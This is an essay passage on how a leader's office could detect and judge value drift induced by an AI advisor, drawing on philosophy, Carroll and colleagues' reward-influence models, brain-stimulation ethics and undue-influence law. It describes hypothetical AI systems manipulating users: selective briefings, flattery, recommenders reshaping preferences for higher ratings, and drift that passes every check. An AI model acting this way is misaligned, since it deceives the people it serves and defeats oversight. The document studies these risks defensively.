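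Independence is harder to arrange, because the people who see a leader most also tend to have the most to lose. *Leveraging informant perspectives to evaluate cognitive decline* (Cacciamani and Tezenas du Montcel, 2025) compared informants' reports on the everyday abilities of 28,559 people with clinicians' assessments of their cognition. Compared with friends, the person's children had 63% higher odds of being in the more accurate group of informants, and spouses and partners had 32% higher odds. The odds were also 19% higher for informants who lived with the person. These findings are about memory and thinking and may not apply to values, but they are a reason to pair an old friend like Ines with a close relative. Neither should work for the government or do business with it. They should also avoid discussing politics with the advisor or any system built on the same model, and write down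 their impressions separately before comparing them.

Notes made at the time would let the confidant judge changes without relying on her memory. Tolea and Galvin (2020), in *Relationship Between Patient and Informant Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Status*, observe that relatives who describe a patient's lifelong personality often describe the person as they were before the illness. After 30 years of friendship, Ines may likewise keep seeing the old Moreau. *The Role of Dyads in Subjective Reporting and Prediction of Cognitive Worsening* adds that an informant's own anxiety, personality and relationship with the person can affect a report. Ines should therefore write down what Moreau said and did, with the date, and keep her interpretation separate.

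Even notes written promptly can be evasive. Grayson dated his account to the month of the stroke, but he left a blank for the name of the person whose wishes had delayed the full public statement. Ines could give a sealed copy of her notes to someone outside the government, on paper so that the advisor can't read them. Moreau may be less frank with a friend who takes notes, so she should agree beforehand to only a short record of their scheduled conversations.

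Moreau's office could also test how well Ines knows her. Before the advisor arrives, Ines predicts Moreau's answers to the 200 baseline questions without seeing them, and again at the retest a year later. Suppose she gets 160 right the first time and 130 the second. A drop that large would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. If Ines's predictions have barely changed, then Moreau's answers have changed and Ines hasn't noticed, so her assurance that Moreau is the same as ever would be weak evidence. If Ines still gets about 160 right but many of her predictions are different, she has noticed the change, and the office can ask why she didn't mention it.

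## Why is drift the leader approves of so hard to flag?

Suppose all four methods work. A comparison with President Moreau's sealed baseline shows that she now ranks mining revenue above forests, and the answers she gives without her advisor have shifted the same way. The log shows that the advisor usually began with revenue, and her friend Ines has noticed the change too. When Moreau's office shows her the evidence, she agrees it is accurate, but says she understands the country better than when she took office and wouldn't go back to her old values. Her staff now know that her values have changed, but not whether anything has gone wrong.

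The work relevant to drift that a leader approves of is mostly philosophy, made up of arguments and invented cases, plus one paper of mathematical models. Nobody appears to have tested any of the proposed answers on a leader.

### Why approval proves little

People often decide whether a preference is someone's own by asking whether that person stands by it after thinking it over. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt illustrated the idea with two drug addicts, as Agnes Callard recounts in *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018). Both want the drug. The unwilling addict rejects his own desire, while the willing addict approves of it, so Frankfurt says that the willing addict identifies with his desire. Applied to a leader with an AI advisor, this test runs into trouble:

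1. A preference is a person's own if they would still approve of it after careful reflection.
2. People reflect by using the values they already hold.
3. An advisor can change those values along with the preference.
4. So a leader whose advisor has changed both will approve of the new preference, however the change came about.

Callard defends the second step, although she writes about how people acquire values, not about AI. Suppose Moreau values revenue, forests and fairness to poor districts. If she asks herself whether revenue matters so much, she answers as someone who already values it, so her answer is biased toward revenue. She could ask instead whether a person who valued only forests and fairness ought to value revenue too. But she isn't that person, so the answer wouldn't tell her what she should value.

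She can still look for conflicts among her values. If she cares about fairness and learns that mining money never reaches the poor districts, she has a reason of her own to doubt her new ranking. Reflection can therefore catch drift that leaves some of her relevant values unchanged, such as when the advisor has changed only her view of forests. It works less well if the advisor has also changed what she counts as fair, because she may then find no conflict.

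The third step is the least certain. In the Hong Kong experiment, a chatbot shifted people's ratings of particular wrongs, but their views on punishment shifted much less consistently. An advisor might change many of a leader's judgements without changing the deeper standards she uses to examine them. No experiment has followed anyone long enough to find out whether this happens.

Even if the third step holds only sometimes, a leader's approval is weak evidence that the advisor didn't steer her. Suppose an advisor persuades some leaders with good reasons and steers others by leaving things out, and 95% of the first group and 90% of the second would later approve of the change. If Moreau's office first thought there was a 50% chance that the advisor had steered her, her approval would lower that to about 49%, and her disapproval would raise it to 67%. These figures are invented, but any plausible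 ones would give a similar result, because both groups mostly approve. Consumers also gave unusually high ratings to many of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged.

### A leader persuaded by good reasons

Some changes that a leader approves of are improvements. Moreau's year could have gone two ways. In one version, the advisor sets out the arguments for and against mining, and Moreau spends a week in a poor mining town, argues with her foresters, and concludes that she used to care too little about poverty. In the other, the advisor rarely mentions wildlife and never mentions paying the district to keep the forest. In both versions, she moves from opening 40% of the forest to opening 56%, stops agonising over leases, and defends her decisions with conviction.

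Neither a comparison with her baseline or with unadvised governors nor a numerical limit on the advisor's influence would distinguish the two versions, and Ines might notice the same loss of hesitation in both. These methods can estimate how far Moreau has moved and whether the advisor moved her, but a large change with a known cause may still be for the better.

The log would differ between the two versions, so it is the most useful record here. But an auditor who loves forests may find a briefing that leaves out wildlife manipulative, while one who agrees with the new Moreau may find the same briefing well edited.

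Real changes are also likely to mix the two versions. *The dual route to value change* proposes that people's values can change by an automatic route or an effortful one, and identifies five causes of change: priming (cues that bring a value to mind), adaptation to circumstances, identification with other people, the wish to stay consistent, and direct persuasion. Moreau might meet all five in a year. Her briefings keep revenue in her mind, she adapts to the pressures of office, she comes to identify with her finance minister, she wants to stay consistent with what she said on television, and the advisor gives her some good arguments. Her office may be unable to say whether the advisor persuaded or steered her, because it did both.

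### Being glad afterwards

The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a case in which everyone who changes is glad they did. In Oxford University Press's *Vampires and life decisions*, she imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends, whose interests and lives used to be like yours, have all accepted. They love it, say they would never go back, and can't explain why to a human. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you become one, and becoming one would change your core preferences. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2017), Paul calls it "awfully suspect" to rely only on your friends' testimony, because their preferences are now those of vampires.

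Moreau's ministers could be in the same position as those friends. If they have all used the advisor for a year and a new minister asks whether it changed them, they may sincerely reply that it did, and for the better. The new minister learns only that they approve of the change, which they probably would whether the advisor had taught them something or merely shifted their values.

But Paul doesn't conclude that the human's view should win. She asks whether the assessment you make before the change or the one you make after is better, and says that choosing to have a first child has the same structure. Many parents say they would never go back, and few people think this means something went wrong. Being glad of a change is therefore not a sign of harmful drift either. Paul suggests choosing such changes according to whether you want to discover who you will become. Moreau never had that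 choice, because she thought she was acquiring a source of information.

Most changes in values are slower than the vampire's bite, a single event that a person can accept or refuse. Thomason's *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, describes how people become parents by imagining parenthood, watching other people's children and deciding in fits and starts, so the moment of decision is only part of a longer process. Good changes also happen in small steps, so the small steps of Moreau's drift are no reason for suspicion.

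Callard's account of aspiration helps distinguish changes a person makes from changes that merely happen to them. Aspiration means working to care about something new. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, explains it with two students in a music class. Brad only wants a good grade. Jane wants to love music but doesn't yet, so she promises herself chocolate for listening to a little more of a symphony. She can't say exactly what she hopes to gain, but she would refuse any route to a good grade that didn't help her appreciate music. Callard says such a person doesn't end up with a new value the way someone might end up with an ulcer or an inheritance. Teachers and parents can help, but only if the person takes part.

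By this standard, Moreau's new priorities would be her own work if she had set out to understand mining towns and used the advisor as a teacher, but not if she had asked for statistics about land and come away caring less about forests. Her early questions in the log might show which happened. Callard also gives authority to the later self, because Jane's efforts succeed or fail by the standards of the music lover she is trying to become. This supports Moreau's later view only if she was trying to become the person who holds it, and nothing in her campaign suggested that she hoped to become a president who would lease the forest.

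Callard's account would make a poor test for manipulation, and she did not design it as one. A minister who visits a prison and comes to care about prisoners hasn't worked at it, yet few would object to the change. Katsafanas mentions that he once loved playing in sandboxes and lost interest without trying to. Effort doesn't guarantee independence either. An advisor could describe a serious stateswoman who puts revenue first, and Moreau could spend a year working hard to become like her. Katsafanas points out that all of Callard's examples involve people who have clear models to learn from, and an advisor could choose the model.

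### The Russian and his wife

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who expects to approve of his own drift and tries to prevent it from taking effect. He will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think he has ceased to exist and regard the man who asks as only his later self. His ideals do fade, and he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

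The case for the earlier self rests on Parfit's view that being the same person over time consists of connections such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, which can be stronger or weaker. Historians can similarly divide a nation's history into medieval England and post-imperial England without making a mistake. If a person changes enough, it may be more accurate to describe their life as a series of selves. The wife made her promise to the young man. If he is gone, nobody can release her from it, just as nobody could release her from a promise to a dead friend to help his children. Doing what her husband now asks might seem to her a betrayal of the man she married.

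The case for the later self begins with how promises ordinarily work. If a friend makes you promise never to give him cigarettes and later begs for one, you can refuse, because addiction clouds his judgement. But Parfit says most of us believe that a person whose judgement isn't clouded can always release us from a promise we made to them. The husband is of sound mind, he knows more about life than he did at twenty, and he is the one who will have to live without the estates.

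In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) uses Parfit's own principles to argue against the wife's refusal. If a self can bind only itself, the young man had no right to sign away land that a later self would inherit. The wife has changed too, and if about 20 years have weakened her connection to the woman who promised, the promise binds her less. The husband has lost his socialism but not all his memories, traits and projects, so he keeps some right to release her. Beck adds that if a change of self is like a death, the wife is now a widow, and the document requires a wife's consent.

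Parfit claims only that his view of identity makes the wife's reasoning more plausible, not that it proves her right. In the 1984 version, which Beck quotes, the young man asks his wife to regard her future husband as his "corrupted later self". In 1973 Parfit had written only "later self". Calling the later self corrupted assumes that the change was for the worse, which is what the wife would need to find out.

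Moreau could make a similar arrangement by asking Ines to hold her to her views on the forest. But the Russian was giving away his own inheritance, whereas Moreau promised voters that she would protect a public forest. That promise gives them a claim on her earlier programme that doesn't depend on any theory of personal identity. They also elected her to use her judgement, though, and they can release her from the promise because she made it to them. She could tell them she has changed her mind and ask for their votes again.

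Neither side's argument depends on why the husband changed. His ideals may have faded because the prospect of wealth made him selfish. Or he may have worked among the peasants for ten years and decided he had been wrong about what justice required. His wife must give the same answer in both cases, refusing if she sides with his earlier self and agreeing if she sides with his later self. To treat the cases differently, she would have to ask how the change came about.

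### Four checks on how the change came about

The philosopher John Christman holds that a person's autonomy with respect to a desire depends partly on how the desire developed. Under his 1991 conditions, quoted in *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended to it. The lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Under his 2009 revision, quoted in *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012), the person must be able to think hard about a value, in varied conditions and knowing how they came by it, without feeling that it has no place in an acceptable story of their life.

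Moreau's office could check this by showing her the considerations that the advisor kept leaving out, and the replays in which its answers leaned towards mining once it had its memory of her opinions. The office would then ask whether she would have accepted this if she had known at the time. If she is angry, that is strong evidence, because she objects even with her new values.

But Moreau may say that the briefings left out wildlife because wildlife wasn't the point. She would then be judging the omission by priorities that it helped to produce. Christman excludes distorted reflection, but to say that Moreau's new priorities distort her reflection, an official must first decide that they aren't really hers, which is what the check was meant to find out.

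Quante thinks Christman's revised condition is too weak. On his reading, someone fails it only if they are so deeply alienated that they can't present a minimally settled sense of themselves to others. A president who explains herself on television every week would pass easily. A review of Christman's book *The Politics of Persons* adds that, on Christman's account, a person can be autonomous while living by deep commitments they have never questioned.

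The check can also reject good changes. A president who learned that a chatbot had rid her of a prejudice might be so humiliated that she rejected the change.

She could answer part of the question before the advisor arrives by adding to her sealed baseline a list of the kinds of influence she would object to, such as an advisor that stops mentioning options because it has learned that she dislikes them. An auditor could then compare the log with a standard that the advisor had no chance to change. This helps most with methods she can foresee and describe. Paul's problem remains, because the earlier Moreau would be judging a change she had not yet undergone. If she was stubborn, she might have listed every way anyone could persuade her.

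Another check sets Moreau's opinion aside and examines whether the process was open to challenge. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites Nora Ammann's work on when a change of values is legitimate. Ammann looks at how the change came about, not whether its result is good. She suggests starting with how far the person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Officials could find out whether Moreau was able to see the advisor's hidden instructions, ask for the opposing case, consult people who disagreed, and stop using the advisor when she liked. Officials who disagreed about mining could still agree on the answers.

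This check is weak because an advisor can steer someone who is free to leave. Moreau could have asked for the case against mining at any time, but she never did, because every briefing seemed complete. People also welcome some changes that come from processes they can't stop. Parents can't return to being childless if they dislike what parenthood is doing to them, and nobody thinks this makes their love for the child illegitimate.

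The office could also check whether the change lasts through a period without the advisor. Carroll and colleagues describe an invented user, Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more, but he returns to his original preferences when it leaves him alone. A break would show that his taste for conspiracies depended on the system.

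In less clear-cut cases, a break from the teacher or advisor shows how firmly a value has taken hold, but not whether the person acquired it properly. Jane might stop listening to symphonies if she had to leave her music class halfway through, even though her wish to love them was entirely her own. A president who adopted a view because of slanted briefings might keep it for the rest of her life.

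Finally, the office could investigate who benefited from the changes in Moreau's views. Suppose that over a year she has come to favour looser rules for AI companies, public money for data centres and a longer contract with the advisor's developer, none of which follows from anything else she believes. Good arguments could explain one such change, but several changes on unrelated subjects that all help the developer would be suspicious. Moreau's changed standards can't affect this check, since nobody has to ask her what she thinks.

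Checking who benefits from a change in the leader's values doesn't catch drift that benefits nobody. An AI can flatter a leader without any plan, and the forest may disappear without earning the developer anything. The check can also flag a change that was right. If Moreau comes to care about rural hospitals and buys the developer's diagnostic software because it is the best available, the developer profits from a change that she and her patients may have good reason to welcome.

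One kind of drift could pass all four checks. Moreau mentions revenue one morning, and the advisor agrees with her. She mentions it more often, and it agrees more warmly. By December she shrugs when she sees the log. She could have stopped or asked for another view at any time, she holds the same opinion after three months without the advisor, and nobody has made any money. The four checks would still catch many worse cases, but they would provide no evidence against this one.

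### What serving a changing person could mean

An office would have fewer changes to judge afterwards if the developer could build an advisor that always acted in the leader's interest. Carroll and colleagues show why that interest is difficult to define when the leader's preferences can change. In their opening example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Now suppose the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, and she endorses what the assistant did, although she would have been horrified at the start.

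Developers usually train an AI system to maximise a reward, which is a score for how good each outcome is, and they normally assume that a person's way of scoring outcomes stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let the scoring change, and let the AI system's actions cause the change. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by every scoring the person could come to have. In that case, one can calculate what is best by the person's earlier preferences or by their later ones, but the mathematics doesn't determine which preferences should decide.

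They compare eight definitions of acting in a person's interest. Two of their invented users, Bob (mentioned above) and Derek, help show the problems. Derek comes from an example of Parfit's. His greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, and he will dislike the life once he has it.

| Which preferences count | Why it sounds right | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | They are the one living through that moment | The AI system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who is then easy to please |
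| Those the person has at the end | People judge best in hindsight | Any influence is acceptable if it leaves the person approving |
| Those the person had at the start | Changes in preferences can't improve the score | The system holds back growth, or makes Derek a poet and keeps him miserable |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | This allows natural growth | The system can't help the person improve beyond that, and can still push Derek into poetry |
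| Current ones, as long as they develop as they would have without the system | This rules out influence | Often the system can do almost nothing |
| Those that apply to the next step only | A system that ignores the future has no reason to shape it | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One set that somebody has judged correct | Some preferences are better than others | Somebody has to choose the set, and the system can still push Derek into poetry |
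| All those the person could come to have | No version of the person ends up worse off than without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Several rows correspond to choices that Moreau's office might make. If the office judges the advisor by her preferences at the end, it accepts her approval. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings, because people rate an answer after the chatbot has had a chance to persuade them. Using her preferences at the start resembles the Russian's document, or an advisor that treats her sealed baseline as its target. This can do harm beyond preserving old-fashioned views. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences and later recovered by himself, the system would try to make him one again.

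The paper also gives a numerical example of the incentive to make people easier to please, which the 2022 recommender study described. Bob scores the first conspiracy video at −100, because he doesn't want it, and each later one at +100. Over three videos the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the later gains outweigh the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people with two possible sets of preferences who can't change back. If the person would give higher scores on average after the change than before it, then over a long enough period the system always does best by changing them.

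Suppose Moreau rates each day's advice out of ten and gives it 6 on average while she still agonises over forests. The advisor's arguments for revenue irritate her, so she gives it 4 for 30 days. After that she makes decisions more easily and gives it 8. Compared with a steady 6, the advisor loses 60 points in the first month and then gains 2 a day, so it breaks even on day 60 and is 610 points ahead after a year. If its developer had trained it to maximise each day's rating separately, it would have gained nothing by arguing for revenue. But training on short-term results can also encourage clickbait, which loses trust over time even though it attracts attention. YouTube explored training its recommender over longer periods partly to avoid this.

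We can't tell from the mathematics which influence is harmful. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same structure can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose the videos teach Bob to read poetry. He dislikes them at first and would never have chosen them, but once he has learned to enjoy poetry he wants one every day. The scores are unchanged, but the system now resembles a good teacher. The two versions of Moreau's year differ in the same way, so an office that measured only her preferences and the advisor's effect on them couldn't tell the versions apart.

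The last definition in the table is the researchers' own proposal for avoiding this judgement. The AI system may influence a person only if every version of that person would be at least as well off as if the system had done nothing. Among the actions that qualify, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. Under this rule, Moreau's advisor could still have warned her about the annex to the logging decree, which no version of her would have wanted to sign. But different versions of her disagree about whether to lease the forest at a fair price, so the advisor might have to stay silent on the kind of question for which a president most wants advice.

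These deliberately simple examples show that each definition can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. The models assume that the AI system knows a person's preferences exactly and that doing nothing has a clear meaning, which it hardly does for an advisor that a president questions every day. Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming exact knowledge strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even then. It also remains if the developer cares only about the user's welfare, and commercial pressure would make it worse.

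They see a choice between systems so cautious that they do very little and systems whose designers have decided which kinds of influence are acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which version of a person to serve. Doctors and courts have to do the same under formal rules.

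## How do doctors and courts treat changes a person approves of?

Doctors and judges regularly have to decide how much weight to give a person's statement that they are content with a change. Doctors can occasionally reverse the change and ask the person again, but judges can't, so they examine how the change came about and who gained from it. The evidence consists of medical case reports, philosophers' arguments, statutes and court judgments. None of it involves AI advisors or heads of government, so applying it to President Moreau is an inference.

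### A patient with an off switch

Deep brain stimulation eases Parkinson's disease by passing a current through electrodes in the brain. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man who became manic three years after surgeons implanted his electrodes. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and lost the ability to make his own decisions. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood and judgement returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed, and no setting in between controlled both conditions.

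The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, lucid but bedridden, or on a psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well. His doctors considered him competent to decide while the stimulation was off, so they relied on the choice he made then. He chose stimulation, and the regional psychiatric hospital admitted him under a legal commitment, as he had wished.

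His approval was more credible because he gave it while lucid. If he had praised his new life while manic, the current might have caused the praise as well as the mania. He didn't have that bias when he was lucid, and he accepted the mania in advance so that he could move. But he was choosing between two bad options, so his answer doesn't show that he approved of what he did with his money when he was manic.

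*On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) explains that most of the stimulator's effects depend on the current and fade within hours of switching it off, though the electrodes leave scars and there may be minor long-term changes in the brain. Doctors can therefore ask a patient the same question with the stimulator on and again with it off, within days. Moreau's office can't do the same with her, because disconnecting her advisor wouldn't remove the effects of a year of earlier advice.

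The man's debts and grandiose ideas also gave the doctors outside evidence about which state had damaged his judgement. But Moreau is lucid with or without her advisor, and nobody can point to a symptom.

### Two answers from one patient

Meier and D'Sa also consider patients who can decide competently whether their stimulator is on or off, but who choose differently in each state. They invent Ruth, whose stimulator helps her Parkinson's disease but lowers her mood. She has bowel cancer and must choose between a simpler operation that leaves the cancer in place and a harder one that tries to remove it. She finds the risks of the harder operation unacceptable with the device on, but feels able to cope with that operation when the device is off. She understands her options equally well both times.

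Ruth is more like Moreau than the Dutch patient is. Meier and D'Sa suggest five ways to handle her conflicting answers. Her doctors could follow the answer she gives in her usual state, her latest answer or her earliest one. They could record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other. Or they could redesign the available treatments until she picks the same one in both states.

Suppose the question is again how much forest to open to mining, and Moreau's own answer has risen from 40% in January to 56% in December. A rule that follows her latest answer gives 56%. So does a rule that follows her usual state, because she now consults the advisor every day. A rule that follows her earliest answer gives 40%. None of these rules depends on why her answer changed.

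The leader's office would use the sealed baseline to show her the old reasons, but Meier and D'Sa identify a weakness in this approach. A patient is always either under the stimulator's influence or not, and so has no neutral position from which to judge both sets of reasons. Patients also often can't separate the effects of the current from their own thinking, and experience both as one coherent story.

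Redesigning the options is more promising for a leader. Officials could look for a plan that Moreau would have accepted in January and still accepts in December, such as opening 40% now and deciding on the rest after a wildlife survey. Her office would then not need to know whether her January or December view was right. Meier and D'Sa warn that doctors who keep adjusting the options may leave the patient with only one option, and officials could do the same to a president.

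They don't say which method is best, since that would mean choosing a theory of what makes a preference authentic. An implant can become part of a person's identity over time, so a patient's authentic preferences may sometimes be those she expresses with the device on. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, argue that a change in someone's values, habits or social roles is not wrong in itself. Nearly everyone goes through one, for instance after a divorce. They think what matters is whether the patient experiences the change as disruptive or liberating.

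Asking patients whether a change feels liberating makes sense when treatment has freed them from a compulsion, but it relies on their own report. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two patients who developed hypomania, a milder form of mania, and had no complaints. Their families reported the harmful behaviour, which stopped when doctors readjusted the brain stimulator. A president who has drifted and is glad of it would also call the change liberating.

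### When an earlier wish conflicts with a contented patient

Doctors can't reverse dementia, so they may have only an earlier statement to compare with what the patient seems to want now. As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met a woman with Alzheimer's disease called Margo. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no particular order and was one of the happiest people he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that, before her illness, Margo had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. If she then caught life-threatening pneumonia, the directive would rule out antibiotics that would probably cure her.

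Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, observes that one can consider such a patient as she is now or in light of her whole life, and that the two views can conflict about what is best for her. He later distinguished experiential interests, which are things worth having because they feel good, from critical interests, such as autonomy, which make a person's life worse if they go unmet. Bae, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, illustrates experiential interests with a casual golfer, whose life would be no worse if he didn't enjoy golf. Dworkin gave critical interests priority and concluded that doctors should follow the directive. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, he thought ignoring it would be the greater cruelty, however cheerful Margo seemed.

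Rebecca Dresser (1995) disagrees with Dworkin in *Dworkin on Dementia*, arguing that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy their lives and take part in them. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputes Dworkin's premise that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. If Margo still cares about something in that deeper way, her present wishes have the same kind of claim as her earlier ones.

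Neither side's argument fully applies to Moreau. Dworkin lets the earlier person decide because he thinks the later one can no longer judge her life as a whole, but Moreau plainly can. Meier and D'Sa note that under the law on treatment, a patient who has capacity is likewise not bound by a decision she made earlier. Dworkin's argument would therefore give little support to a letter in which the newly elected Moreau forbade her later self to lease the forest, even though the letter resembles Margo's directive.

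Dresser's argument relies on Margo's present contentment, which matters because Margo is the one who would die. Moreau's contentment is a weaker reason to accept her new priorities, because the people living beside the mine will bear most of the consequences. The dispute still shows that doctors assess a patient's ability to decide separately from whether they agree with the decision. An office that called Moreau incapable because she now favours mining would confuse these two questions.

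### How courts examine a will

A person who signs a will under someone else's influence may sincerely mean it, and has usually died by the time anyone objects, so sincerity does little to settle whether the influence was improper. Under the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *Hickey v. Hickey* (1948), anyone alleging undue influence must establish four things: the person making the will was susceptible to influence, someone had the opportunity to influence them, that someone was disposed to do so, and the result suggests that it happened.

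A claim in a 1937 Wisconsin Supreme Court case shows how the four elements of undue influence fit together. A mother had planned to leave her son Guy's share in a form that would stop him from squandering it. The person contesting her will claimed that she gave up this "firmly fixed purpose" only because Guy and a nurse he had found for her influenced her. On that account, her growing feebleness made her susceptible, the nurse's daily care created the opportunity, Guy's wish for the money gave him the disposition to influence her, and the abandoned plan was the result.

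In a later Wisconsin case, Justice Hansen defined susceptibility as being open to undue influence by the particular person the challenger accuses. So Moreau could be immovable in parliament and still be susceptible to an advisor she trusts.

California law defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and leads to an unfair result, according to Public.Law's *CA Welf and Inst Code Section 15610.70*. Courts must consider how vulnerable the person was, including through isolation or dependency, and how much authority the influencer seemed to have. They must also consider tactics such as haste, secrecy and claims of expertise, and whether the result departs from what the person previously intended, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*. An unfair result alone does not prove undue influence.

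People who challenge a will on the grounds of undue influence often fail. Church Law & Tax's *Court Ruled Elderly Widow Was Not the Victim of "Undue Influence"* reports a case in which church organisations claimed that a widow's physician had influenced her will. The court rejected the claim, which required evidence beyond suspicion that she had become "a mere puppet". Blake Morgan's *Modernising wills law* explains that courts in England don't presume coercion, so challengers must prove that someone coerced the person who made the will.

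The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, thinks this protects vulnerable people too little. Its 2025 report, as quoted by Today's Wills and Probate, says that influence often happens "behind closed doors" and that challengers may be unable to prove coercion after a death. The Commission's *Recommendations to modernise wills law to promote testamentary freedom* would let courts infer undue influence from reasonable grounds for suspicion. Moreau's office would be better placed than a court to detect such influence, because a complete interaction log records what happened in private and she is alive to answer questions.

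### When trust shifts the burden of proof

English courts are readier to suspect influence over gifts and contracts between living people than over wills. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls, who wrote the leading opinion, relied on an 1807 judgment for the principle that a court should investigate "how the intention was produced".

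The person who alleges undue influence normally has to prove it. But if she shows that she trusted the other party with her financial affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation, the court may infer undue influence unless the other party provides one. She doesn't need evidence of threats or pressure. In some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, she doesn't even have to prove the trust, because the law treats the influence as given.

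Lord Nicholls kept the second condition, that the transaction must call for an explanation, because if trust alone were enough, every birthday present from a child to a parent would be suspect. The worse the deal is for the vulnerable person, the stronger the explanation must be.

Suppose that Moreau, after a year of daily consultations, extends the developer's contract by ten years at double the price and without competing bids. Under a rule like this one, the developer would have to explain the deal, and Moreau's critics wouldn't have to prove that the AI advisor had steered her. Her decision to lease the forest at a fair price would probably not trigger the rule, because governments lease land for revenue all the time, and slow drift can produce hundreds of decisions that each look just as ordinary.

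The judgment also suggests that a second opinion may not protect a leader from an advisor's influence. Lord Nicholls wrote that someone may fully understand a transaction and still enter into it under another person's influence. Outside advice counts only if it had an "emancipating effect", which the court must judge from all the evidence. The Law Society's *Undue influence* reports that many negligence claims arose because solicitors saw their role in such transactions as little more than a formality.

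If the foresters briefed Moreau five minutes before she signed a lease, that would prove she knew what the lease said. Her office would learn more from how she has responded to independent briefings over time. If they sometimes change her mind, she is still open to other views. If 30 in a row have made no difference, she may have had good reasons each time, but officials shouldn't cite the briefings as evidence that she decided freely.

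### Which signs fit an AI advisor?

Several of the signs courts look for have counterparts in Moreau's case, and her office could check most of them without asking whether she approves of the change.

| Sign of undue influence | Counterpart for an AI advisor | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from other advice | Strong, though she may isolate herself because the advisor is quicker | Her diary, her calls, her friend Ines |
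| Control of information | Partial, because the advisor selects facts but she can read other sources | The log, against a list of what a full briefing would cover |
| Apparent authority | Strong, especially if she stops checking its claims | Whether she cites it to end arguments |
| Haste or secrecy | Weak, because she usually sets the pace and decides what to keep private | Decisions that skipped the usual consultation |
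| Help in preparing the document | Weak, because it drafts good and bad decisions alike | Earlier drafts |
| Departure from a settled plan | Strong | The sealed baseline, her votes and her election programme |
| Benefit to the influencer | Strong for the developer or whoever writes the instructions | Contracts and rules that affect them |
| Wish for an improper favour | None for the software, though the people behind it may have one | Hidden instructions and the developer's correspondence |
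| Illness or frailty | Usually none | Her doctor |

The largest difference is motive. Guy, if the claim against him was true, wanted his mother's money. A flattering advisor may push Moreau towards mining even though nobody connected with the advisor wants a mine. A court that insisted on a culprit would find none and might let the result stand.

A court has to guess at a nephew's disposition because it can't make him live through the same year again to see whether he would always have pressed his aunt to change her will. An auditor can replay Moreau's questions to the old version of the advisor and measure its tendency instead, whether or not anyone intended it.

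Some lawmakers have removed the need for proof in conflicts of interest. A former California statute, as described by the state's Supreme Court, listed seven categories of people who could not validly receive certain gifts by will, including carers of the dependent adult making the gift. A similar rule could bar an AI advisor's developer from contracts on which its system had advised the leader, without requiring evidence about her state of mind. But it would also exclude a developer whose product was the best, just as a ban on gifts to carers can defeat a patient's sincere wish.

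### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who judges a change of mind can override one that was real or honour one that somebody induced. Stricter rules against one error make the other more common. Suppose Moreau's office could estimate the probability that her advisor had improperly induced the change, and could put a number on the harm of each error. Overriding her would do less expected harm than honouring her decision only if

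probability of inducement > harm of overriding a real change ÷ (harm of overriding a real change + harm of honouring an induced one)

If overriding a real change is nine times as harmful as honouring an induced one, her office should be more than 90% sure the change was induced before it overrides it. If instead honouring an induced change is three times as harmful, 25% is enough. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the formula shows why courts don't use one standard for everything. The "mere puppet" test protects the last wishes of people who really preferred their doctor to their church, but it also lets some induced wills stand. The rule in Etridge catches more abuses of trust, but a court may also undo a sincere, generous gift because the recipient can't explain it well enough.

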